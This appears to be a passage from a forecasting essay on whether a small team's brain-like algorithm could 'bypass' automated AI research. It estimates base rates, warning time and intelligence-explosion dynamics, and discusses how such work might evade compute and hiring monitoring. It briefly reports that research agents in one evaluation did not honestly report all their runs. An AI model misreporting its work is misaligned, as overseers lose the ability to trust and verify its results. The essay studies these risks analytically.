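This is a good argument about how fast companies would react, and Muon's history supports it. Seven people invented the method, and Moonshot had scaled it up within months. The argument is weaker on who would make the discovery. The companies Alexander describes don't look for a new paradigm until LLMs stall, so a small team that finds one before then would have had little competition. The plan also assumes that someone has already proposed an idea that would work. If the missing idea is as hard to find as Byrnes thinks, thousands of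 researchers could spend a few months trying every existing proposal and make no progress.

AI companies are already looking for the next algorithm. The AI news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer architecture, to study new network designs. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, as betting on another new design with "as big of a gain" as the Transformer had over the LSTM, and as saying that he would look for it with AI's help. Gundlach extrapolates that the Transformer's gain was more than 1,000-fold at large scale once researchers also balanced model size and data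 correctly, which is roughly the gain that Byrnes's scenario needs.

But some of the people best placed to find a new paradigm have left the large companies. David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work and was the senior author of the DiscoRL paper, raised more than $1 billion in April for Ineffable Intelligence, which is trying to build superintelligence that learns by trial and error, with no human examples. Yann LeCun left Meta after years of arguing that LLMs would never reach human level, and his startup AMI Labs has also raised more than $1 billion. It builds *world models*, networks that learn to predict the consequences of an action. Both companies can buy a lot of compute, so a discovery at either one would probably be made with a large computer.

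It also matters whether the next algorithm can be added to an LLM. In the comments on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post, one reader summarized Byrnes as saying that a system trained to imitate people can't become one that keeps learning for itself, however much reward training it gets afterwards. Another thought that companies leave out continual learning mainly for practical reasons, since they replace their models every few months. If Byrnes is right, companies could reuse their chips but would have to train new models from scratch.

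A third reader explained why such systems might look bad at first. If an early version learned on the job 100 times more slowly than a person, someone would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of 5 to 10, and nobody would want to use it. A company that spent a few weeks on each proposal might reject the right one, and agents that behaved like those in the shadow evaluations would reject it even sooner.

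### Will LLMs remain tools?

Byrnes replies that LLMs will go on helping human researchers without replacing them, as search engines have. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he complains that people who focus on LLMs admit, if asked, that AI algorithms might change before superintelligence arrives, but then answer every other question as if the algorithms won't change.

The comparison with a search engine is already out of date, because no search engine can choose a series of experiments better than an expert from a leading AI company. Byrnes can accept this and still say that the decisive idea will come from people, and the evidence from InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations supports him for now. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who heads the research organization Convergent Research, told Transformer that an LLM might invent a way to learn continually even if scaling alone never produced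 one, "because it's a researcher". He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks getting outside the current paradigm will be too hard for LLMs.

There is no good test of that last claim. InnovationEval asked its agents to improve LLM training, so they had no reason to leave the paradigm. A fairer test would give an agent only the research published before 2012 or 2017 and see whether it came up with anything like AlexNet or the Transformer. That would be difficult, because today's models learned about both in training.

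### A few people with many agents

So far, small teams have pursued unusual ideas, while large companies have used many agents to automate research. But anyone can now rent agents. At TasteVal's prices, $100,000 pays for about 350 attempts at a research problem by Opus 5.5, or 11 by human experts.

A small team may gain more from research agents than a large company does. In the shadow evaluations, the agents were good at engineering, which a small team is short of, and bad at sticking with an unusual idea, which such a team can do itself. Byrnes's researchers would once have needed years to code and test their variations, but with agents the same few people could do it in months. Extra chips also help a rich competitor only up to a point. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, a larger cluster allows more experiments at once, but researchers still have to learn from one round before planning the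 next.

Checking the agents' work would be a manageable problem. Suppose agents test 1,000 ideas, only one of which works, and 5% of the others look good by chance. The team would see about 51 apparent successes. If it repeated those experiments, only two or three false successes would remain alongside the real one. This takes little extra work as long as the agents report all their runs honestly, which the agents in InnovationEval did not do.

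Large companies have the same agents, as well as better ones that they haven't released. New companies are also trying to combine a small group of excellent researchers with automation from the start. Two examples are Discovery Loop, the startup founded by Jeff Dean and others from Google, and Recursive Superintelligence, whose founders include Richard Socher, a former chief scientist of Salesforce. Both want to automate AI research, so neither is trying to bypass automation. But they show that automating research no longer requires an organization with thousands of employees.

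Suppose three people with a modest budget define a good measure of human-like learning, and their agents find an algorithm that does extremely well on it. Because the agents proposed the method, the discovery would count as automated research and would not meet the definition of a bypass. But it would be just as sudden as one. Most AI research elsewhere might still depend on people at that point, and outsiders would have had no more chance to notice the project than if the three people had found the algorithm themselves.

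## How likely is a bypass?

A bypass has never happened, so any estimate of its likelihood depends on comparisons with other events. The broadest comparison is with technology in general. AI Impacts spent about five years on its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which collected examples of sudden jumps in technology, from pyramids to missiles, to learn whether AI is likely to make such a jump on its way to the human level.

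### Sudden jumps in other technologies

The group called a jump a *discontinuity* and measured it by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and normally rises by 2 a year, and five years later somebody reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. Jumps of 10 to 100 years counted as moderate and longer ones as large. The group also judged whether each jump was *robust*, meaning that it clearly broke with the earlier trend, which is hard to establish when the earlier data are sparse or erratic.

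They found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress in 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 of the large ones were robust. Those 14 came from ten events, because one invention can break several records.

| Event | Record it broke | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of an explosive for its weight | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
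| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of a structure | Over 1,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of a ship | About 400 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
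| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature for superconductivity | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) looked at how each discontinuity came about. Some were familiar things built at an unusual size. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought that would be good. It lost money for years and never filled its holds.

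Other jumps came from a technology that had been improving before it could compete. Planes got faster after 1903, but none could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then planes were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners, so the record jumped. Byrnes expects something similar from a brain-like algorithm, which could improve for years without beating an LLM at anything.

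The superconductor is the best precedent for an idea that surprised the experts. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. A 1957 theory seemed to rule this out above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986, two researchers at IBM found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin, and within a year a related material passed 90. Byrnes uses the nuclear chain reaction as a precedent, but turning that new physics into a bomb cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, which no small team could have paid.

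The size of a jump also depends on what you measure. The 1858 cable was so slow that a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. A bypass would need a jump in nearly every kind of intellectual work at about the same time.

Jumps were much rarer in the things people cared about most. The group classed 16 of the trends as features of products, such as the size of ships, and these had 73 of the 88 jumps. Another six trends, which measured roughly what a product was for, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, had only two jumps, neither large. AI companies are trying to improve general ability, so AI probably has more in common with these six trends, though six is a very small sample.

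A jump is often the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the trends sharply changed their growth rate, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterward.

These numbers probably overstate how often jumps happen, and AI Impacts (2019) treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The group gathered about 90 suggestions of possible jumps, many of them by asking on Facebook and Quora, and mostly studied cases that looked promising. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, but a random selection of trends would probably have fewer. On average, a trend had 0.001 such jumps a year, or one in a thousand years. The group may also have missed jumps because it followed some trends for only a short time, but this bias is smaller.

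### How big is a bypass on this scale?

Two of the 38 trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of its trend. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace.

But AI progresses so quickly that even a moderate jump, equal to ten years of ordinary progress, would require a gain of about 20,000-fold at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. The 1,000-fold gain in Byrnes's scenario equals only seven years of progress. So the history of technology is good evidence that jumps equal to a century of progress are rare, but Byrnes's scenario requires a much smaller one.

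### Two guesses at the yearly rate

AI's history gives a higher rate. In the earlier tally, small teams completed three of the seven famous leaps with compute they could afford. The oldest, TD-Gammon, dates from 1992, so the rate is three in 34 years, or about one a decade. Counting the doubtful cases differently gives a total of two to five, or 0.06 to 0.15 a year.

A rate of 0.1 a year is only a rough upper limit on the chance of a bypass, because none of these leaps took AI from obscurity to general superhuman ability. If one in seven such leaps did that, there would be about 0.014 bypasses a year.

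Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has rarely or never happened, gives the same number. If an event has happened k times in n years, the rule estimates the chance of it happening next year as (k + 1) / (n + 2). There has been no bypass in the 70 years since AI became a research field in 1956, so the estimate is 1/72, or about 0.014.

The agreement is a coincidence, and Laplace's rule is crude. It gives the same 1 in 72 for anything that hasn't happened in 70 years, however far-fetched. The answer also depends on when you start counting. For most of those 70 years, a small team could not have afforded a human lifetime's worth of compute, so that period was hardly a fair test of Byrnes's idea. Counting only the last five years gives 1 in 7, which is above the upper guide.

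### A race with automated research

A small team also has to get there before AI research is automated. The simplest way to estimate its chances is to treat the two as runners in a race, each with a constant chance of finishing at any moment. If small teams produce bypasses at a rate of s a year and automated research arrives at a rate of a, then

> P(small team first) = s / (s + a)

For example, if automated research is three times as likely as a small team to finish in any given week, the small team has a one in four chance of finishing first.

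Forecasters usually give a median date for automated research, the date by which they think it is 50% likely to have arrived. If the rate a is constant, it equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the median wait in years. A median wait of one year gives a rate of 0.693 per year, and a median wait of ten years gives 0.069.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, now expects a wait of about one year. Greenblatt told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, about four and a half years from now. Someone who thinks LLMs will stall soon might expect a wait of ten years.

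| Rate of small-team bypasses | Median wait of 1 year | 4.5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (one leap a decade) | 13% | 39% | 59% |
| 0.014 (Laplace's rule) | 2% | 8% | 17% |

The odds of the small team winning are s divided by a. Lengthening the wait for automated research from one year to ten multiplies those odds by 10, and raising the leap rate from the Laplace's rule estimate to one a decade multiplies them by about 7, so the wait matters slightly more within this table. But the leap rate is more uncertain than the table shows. At AI Impacts' rate of 0.001 a year, the small team would win only 0.1% to 1.4% of the time.

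Greenblatt's own probabilities fit the lower row better. He gives a 10% chance of a sudden two-year jump, from any source, before full automation. If the median wait for full automation is 4.5 years, that implies about 0.017 such jumps a year. A bypass requires much more than a two-year jump, so its rate should be even lower.

### What the race leaves out

The rates are not really constant. Automated research depends on abilities that are improving steadily, so it may be very unlikely for a while and then almost certain. If it arrives on a fixed date, either one or ten years from now, the small team's chances range from 1% to 63%. This is almost the same range as before, so the assumption of constant rates matters less than the rates themselves.

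A late start for the small team matters more. If small teams have no chance until mid-2030 (the early end of Byrnes's range) and then succeed at a rate of 0.1 per year, they win 46% of the time when the median wait for automated research is ten years, but only 1% when it is one year.

Better and cheaper AI should raise both rates. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), estimates that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work by AI agents that costs $1 million today would cost about $16,000 in three years. Training a very different algorithm would get cheaper more slowly, because much of the saving comes from improvements to existing AI models. Better hardware alone cuts the cost only about 1.5-fold a year.

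If cheaper AI doubled both rates, one side would win sooner, but each side's chances would stay the same. But small teams may gain more than large companies. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) mentions a 16-year-old student whose AI pipeline, running from her laptop, helped solve conjectures in combinatorics. However, combinatorial conjectures are a favorable case for AI, and the large companies have better agents and far more chips.

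The two rates also depend on each other. If LLMs stall, automated research will take longer, and researchers and investors will turn to other ideas. Suppose there is an 80% chance that LLMs keep improving and automated research has a median wait of one year, and a 20% chance that they stall and it has a median wait of ten years. The overall chance that a small team wins is then 22% at a rate of 0.1 per year, or 5% at a rate of 0.014. In both cases, more than half of that chance comes from the scenario in which LLMs stall, so even someone fairly confident in LLMs should consider that scenario.

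Finally, the race leaves out large groups at big companies, which could also find the new algorithm before research is automated. That would still be a bypass, though not by a small team. Counting all seven leaps instead of three doubles the rate to about 0.2, and raises the chance that people find the algorithm first to 23% with a one-year wait and 75% with a ten-year wait. These figures are rough upper limits, for the same reason as before.

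### Which events should count?

The largest disagreement is over the reference class, the set of past events to compare a bypass with. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes accepts that the record of other technologies counts against his view but puts more weight on the human cortex. The cortex is good evidence that a better algorithm is possible but weak evidence about when people will find one, just as birds were evidence that flight was possible thousands of years before people built an airplane.

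People who forecast AI from the history of technology can still disagree about which technologies it resembles. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* raises the possibility that AI will be more like big ships or buildings than like lasers or nuclear weapons, and will mostly consist of larger versions of things that already exist. Ships and buildings did jump in size, but usually because somebody decided to pay for an enormous one. GPT-3 was that kind of jump, and a small team can't make one. Even a closer resemblance to lasers or nuclear weapons wouldn't guarantee a jump. Penicillin and the Haber process, which turns nitrogen from the air into fertilizer, transformed the world without a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

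The same data can also give very different rates depending on whether we count by years or by records. AI Impacts found 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, but 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If AI researchers set ten notable records a year and each had a 1.4% chance of being such a jump, there would be a 13% chance of at least one a year, over 100 times the other estimate. Counting by years ignores how fast AI is moving, while counting by records gives a small improvement after a month the same chance of being a large jump as a new record-setting bridge after a decade. The true rate is probably somewhere in between.

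### Do experts think AI needs a new paradigm?

A bypass is more likely if LLMs can't reach the human level without a fundamentally new idea. The best-known survey on this is by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). It had 475 respondents, 67% from universities and 19% from companies. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

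Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, so the 76% may come from a self-selected part of the 475. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a body, for example. The survey accompanied a report by 24 researchers, who listed weaknesses such as poor long-term planning and an inability to learn continually, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The researchers worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before AI agents could match experts at choosing experiments or help prove the Riemann hypothesis, so respondents might answer differently now.

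More recent sources still suggest that AGI requires further advances. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that today's methods are insufficient for human-level AGI. Hassabis says AGI needs continual learning, long-term planning, better memory and greater consistency, but sees a "very good chance" of AGI within five years (The Decoder, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*). A Stanford study found that scaling is hitting limits, according to Constantin (2026, *Stanford AI100 report*), though OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is evidence against that.

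This doesn't mean that most experts expect a bypass. An expert can think that scaling isn't enough and still expect the large companies to add what is missing. Genewein and colleagues count continual learning and better memory as *evolutions* of the current paradigm, because a large research community is already working on them with the biggest models. They reserve the term *paradigm shift* for more dramatic changes, such as completely new network designs or ways of training, and expect these to come mostly after the current approach has reached its limits. They call predicting such shifts "near impossible", but warn against dismissing them for that reason.

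## How much warning would there be?

Even if nobody can predict a bypass, outsiders might notice one in progress. Their time to react would depend on several separate delays.

### Four clocks

- The *demonstration clock* runs from the core idea to the first system that uses it to make a leap.
- The *recognition clock* runs from that demonstration until people outside the team understand how important it is.
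- The *takeoff clock* runs from recognition to superhuman AI.
- The *copying clock* runs from one group's success until other groups can repeat it.

How long takeoff lasts matters most to outsiders, because they can't respond until they recognize what is happening, and the developers keep working in the meantime. If a team needs one year to turn its demonstration into superhuman AI, and everyone else needs two years to recognize the demonstration's importance, outsiders get no warning.

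The table breaks down the delay for each of the seven famous leaps. Specialists usually recognize a method before it has a wide effect, so the last column is an upper limit on how long recognition took.

| Leap | Years from idea to demonstration | Years from demonstration to wide effect |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | 4 | 23 |
| AlexNet | 23 | Up to 2 |
| Transformer | 3 | 2 |
| AlphaZero | Under 1 | 2 |
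| GPT-3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Diffusion | 5 | 2 |
| Reasoning models | 2 | Under 1 |

The typical leap took about two years after its demonstration to have a wide effect. Byrnes expects the new method to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years or less, so if recognition took as long as usual, it could get to superintelligence before most people took it seriously. But recognition would probably be faster this time, because a machine that could run a company would attract more attention than one that gained two BLEU points in translation.

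None of the seven leaps produced AI that outdoes people at everything, so they are little help in estimating how long takeoff would take. Games provide some limited evidence. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt estimated that between hours 15 and 40 of a training run, AlphaGo Zero went from the level of about the thousandth-best human player to somewhat better than the best. He also pointed out that the development of chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill. A single training run can be much faster than the research that leads up to it, so the amount of warning depends a lot on how good the method already is when somebody first runs it at full scale.

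Copying can be fast even when the inventor keeps the method secret. DeepSeek explained how to train a reasoning model four months after OpenAI announced one. Byrnes thinks takeoff would be even sharper if others learned how the new AI worked. The only way he sees to slow it down is for one group to be far ahead, keep its algorithm secret and use its lead for careful testing, and he thinks this would gain months at best. That secrecy would also keep outsiders from finding out that the algorithm existed.

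### Why did past leaps take so long?

Much of the delay came from waiting for chips, data and money. Convolutional networks needed fast GPUs and labeled photographs, and Stable Diffusion needed a company to pay for its training. Byrnes notes that the five years between the first LLMs and GPT-4 included building huge data centers and training a large pool of experts, and that his algorithm would require neither. A method that ran on ten chips and learned from its own experience could avoid nearly all of this waiting.

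Other causes of delay would remain. A bigger budget might not have helped TD-Gammon's method in chess and Go, capsule networks didn't suit the existing chips and software, and diffusion models were unfashionable.

A good idea can also be hard to recognize. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might make small models worse and large ones better. Suppose a new method needs ten times as much compute as an LLM to get the same result at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, as the Transformer's did. It would match the LLM's efficiency at about 2×10²¹ FLOP. An experiment of that size would cost only about $1,400 at the 2025 price, but few people would pay for it after seeing the first result.

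A new learning algorithm could still take decades to reach a demonstration, while the delays after the demonstration shrank. Shorter delays would mean less warning, because the wait for chips and money is the part of the process that outsiders can see. A company that needs a new data center has to find land, electricity and investors, and journalists write about all three.

### What can outsiders watch?

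Six kinds of signal are available now. The table shows how well each would work in three situations.

| Signal | Small team with little compute | Small team renting a lot of compute | Automated research inside a large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and data-center power | No | The cloud provider would know, but the public might not | Shows how much compute the company has, but not who does the research |
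| Very large training runs | No | Yes, if the team or the provider reports them | Shows the run, but not whether AI designed it |
| Benchmark trends | Only once the team lets others test its system | Only once the team lets others test its system | Yes, but late, because companies use new models internally first |
| Published papers | Possibly, among thousands of others | Possibly, unless investors want secrecy | Rarely |
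| Hiring | Probably not | Perhaps, if the founders are well known | Yes, but slowly |
| Company disclosures | No | Only if the team volunteers them | The best signal, but patchy |

Hardware-based signals work well for large projects. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the world's AI computing power is much easier to track because relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of it. An early brain-like system that needed 1,000 human lifetimes of compute would occupy about 38,000 H100s for three months, even if they ran at full speed. The chips would draw 27 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 20,000 American homes.

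Byrnes's ten H100s would draw 7 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Barnett thinks limits on training compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Byrnes's guess for human-level AI is one gaming GPU. A team might also spread a large training run over many small clusters. Internet providers could look for unusual data transfers between them, but a competent team might be able to hide the transfers.

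Most benchmarks measure what a system can do on the day of the test, which limits the warning they can give. Byrnes points out that an AI that keeps learning might fail a question, then work out the answer later. Its score would be a poor guide to what it would soon know, even though it accurately measured what the AI knew at the time.

Published papers are probably the best chance of spotting a small team early. Byrnes expects the new algorithm to come from researchers who play with toy models and post their results online, so some of the key steps may appear in public. But they would be hard to pick out. The Transformer paper appeared at a conference with 679 papers, and a reader who correctly dismissed 99% of the unimportant ones would still have had about seven false alarms. Very few readers are that good, and even they might have dismissed the important paper.

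Hiring could expose a secret government program. Barnett notes that relatively few people can meaningfully advance frontier AI, so somebody might notice if the best of them disappeared into one. But three colleagues who already work together don't need to recruit anyone. Well-funded startups are easier to find. Safe Superintelligence, for example, was well known from the start, but outsiders couldn't tell from that whether its method worked.

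Investment is a broader clue to which ideas people take seriously. In early 2026, Byrnes told Liron that learning by trial and error, the branch of AI that interests him most, was "kind of a forgotten backwater these days". That April, David Silver raised more than $1 billion for a company based on it. The funding shows that the general approach is attracting attention, but it's no evidence that anyone is close.

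### Automated research may be hard to see too

The automation route may also be hard to see coming, although people who worry about a bypass sometimes assume it would be visible. The best source on this is *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which describes a closed workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. The participants came from leading AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits. They disagreed about whether automated research would make AI progress explode or level off, and concluded that it may be difficult to detect an explosion in advance or rule one out.

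One reason is that both sides can explain away evidence against them. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, skeptics could treat this as a sign of limited intelligence. People who expected an explosion could reply that the models just needed better software tools and would then catch up quickly. When AI automates more research tasks, people who expect an explosion think this will speed up the automation of everything else. Skeptics answer that these were the easy tasks, with clear instructions and clear measures of success.

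If a company announced that it had automated 80% of its research, it would be on schedule according to both forecasts, so the figure wouldn't settle which one is right. Suppose AI does that 80% instantly and people do the other 20% at their old speed. Research then goes five times as fast. If the last 20% is never automated, research stays at that speed, however good AI becomes at the rest. (This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much one slow step holds back a whole program.) If AI soon takes over the last 20% as well, that limit no longer applies.

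Toner and colleagues rank research tasks in four levels, from engineering at the bottom through running experiments and coming up with ideas to strategy and leadership at the top. They warn that there may be little evidence of progress on the higher levels until shortly before full automation, and in January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two. InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations now test some of these skills, and agents have so far done badly on both. If agents suddenly did well on both, that would be one of the clearest warnings available.

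Most of the other evidence is inside the companies. Toner and colleagues think research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company. Hiring might change too late to give warning, because a company could keep employing researchers after AI had sidelined them. Companies voluntarily publish some useful figures, but they have reasons to be selective. Collecting the data takes work, competitors could learn from it, and a flattering story helps attract investors.

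OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark agree that this is a problem. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), they and their co-authors write that substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. They found that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or don't specify which figures to report. To detect the start of an intelligence explosion, they would track the share of research contributions that come from AI and how fast algorithms become more efficient.

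The sudden speedup in OpenAI's pretraining loss, for example, began in early 2026, but the company didn't publish the record until November. If a real explosion had begun at the same time, outsiders wouldn't have seen that curve for most of a year. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if past returns to research continue and no other bottleneck appears, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A ten-month delay would use up more than half of that time.

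It's also unclear how anyone would act on the numbers. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic hasn't proposed a level at which its measures of automation and oversight would trigger limits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that no real-time indicators yet exist to give early warning of rapid gains in ability.

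Still, automated AI research would probably give more warning than a small team's new algorithm. Outsiders know which companies to watch, and any of those companies' thousands of employees might speak up. There may also be a delay between automating AI research and AI becoming useful in other fields. Some of the workshop's participants thought that an AI good at AI research would need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, before it was much use in biology or business. A brain-like AI wouldn't give people that extra time, because it would learn unfamiliar work quickly.

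### Would weak versions come first?

Byrnes expects that nobody, perhaps not even its developers, will put the new kind of AI to serious use before it becomes superintelligent. Training would be so cheap that the developers wouldn't need revenue from one version to fund the next. An engineer could spend a month making the system much better instead of turning the current version into a product. The developers might also hold off because they had safety or ethical worries, or wanted time to study it. He allows that an early version might make money in a niche such as robotics.

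This is believable for a few researchers who care mostly about the science. It is less believable for a startup, whose investors usually want a demonstration, or for academics, who build careers on publishing. Both have reasons to show a system that is only promising.

A commenter on the essay who had worked for years in a lab that modeled the cortex hoped that such systems would "learn badly before they learn well". The commenter thought it would take a lot of experiments to reproduce the way the cortex learns, and doubted that this way of learning would be vastly more efficient than an LLM, because it evolved to suit the brain's hardware and not computer chips. If so, people could watch a machine learn new things clumsily for a while. Most people think hard about a danger only when it is immediate and obvious, so even a clumsy demonstration might change a lot of minds.

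Byrnes answered that the clumsy period has been going on for decades. Researchers already have toy models of the brain's algorithms and are trying to make them run efficiently.

So both of them expect weak versions, but they disagree about whether a weak version would do anything people noticed. LLMs make one harder to notice, because each new LLM raises the standard for looking impressive. A machine with the mind of a bright five-year-old would have astonished people in 2015. Today it would look useless next to Claude, even if it had learned everything from a few years of its own experience.

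Outsiders could partly solve this by measuring how systems learn as well as what they can do. They could give a system an unfamiliar game or office job and plot its performance against hours of practice. A brain-like AI in its early stages might start far below an LLM but improve much faster. Toner and colleagues list the ability to pick up new facts and skills on the fly among the most valuable things to track, but note that few good measures of it exist.

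Seeing no weak versions is more reassuring if teams close to a bypass usually leave visible traces. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a small team is within two years of a bypass. If 90% of such teams would have left traces by now, seeing none should lower the estimate to about 0.5%. If only 10% would have, as Byrnes's view suggests, the estimate should fall only to about 4.5%.

Positive evidence would be more useful. The commenter's view would gain support if a non-LLM system learned several unrelated real-world jobs with as much practice as a human needs, but did them poorly until it had years of further work and larger computers. Customers paying high prices for a slow, unreliable version would also support that view. Byrnes's view would gain support if a brain-inspired system went from useless to better than every rival in one difficult area, such as controlling unfamiliar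 robots, within a few months and after only small changes to its algorithm.

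## How would a bypass change takeoff scenarios and the rules built on them?

In most takeoff scenarios, powerful AI comes from a few companies with large data centers, and most rules proposed for those scenarios are based on the same assumption. A bypass could make that assumption wrong. The size of the error would depend on what the new algorithm does and who has the computers to use it.

### How the automation models work

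In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought built a simple model of a software intelligence explosion. In their model, better software provides more automated researchers, but improvements get harder to find because researchers make the easy ones first.

The number that decides which force wins is called r. Davidson defines it as how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose r is 2. Each doubling of the software then takes 1.41 times as much effort as the one before, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes only 0.71 times as long. In general:

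> time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 1,000-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. For example, if efficiency doubles every 12 months and effort every 18, r is 1.5. They concluded that r is probably above 1. A later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

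Scale-dependent improvements could make r look too high, because part of their measured gain comes from growth in compute, and compute would hardly change during a software intelligence explosion.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the error is small and illustrates it with made-up numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3×10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. A fairer test is to train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the new algorithms are really 2.5 times as efficient.

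That correction lowers r by about a quarter. The explosion would still happen if the original estimate were 1.5, which would fall to 1.14, but not if it were 1.2, which would fall to 0.91. So a modest error matters if r is close to 1. Davidson wants companies to publish the data needed to check the estimate.

Two other models make an explosion look less likely. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that algorithms improve because companies spend more on compute. Their model rules out a software-only explosion. It also implies that the length of the tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to compute, so progress would slow if growth in the supply of chips slowed. They say their experimental support for this is limited.

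In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) accepts that automation could produce a huge number of researchers but doubts that they could all be useful at once. If two teams discover the same algorithm, they have achieved no more than one team would have alone. Some work also has to happen in order. No number of engineers can double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them. Trammell adds that copies of one AI model tend to share biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

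In Trammell's model, an explosion requires both r above 1 and improvement in the ability to divide up research. If that ability keeps up with the number of researchers, Forethought's result stands. If it improves more slowly, the explosion is slower, or growth becomes faster without accelerating indefinitely. Hardly anyone has measured this ability. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, to see when extra agents stop helping.

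### AI 2027 and the November forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story of this kind. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading company and reaches superintelligence within 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year when they published it, though their median estimates were later.

Progress at first fell behind the AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed.

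Three months later they changed a lot. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

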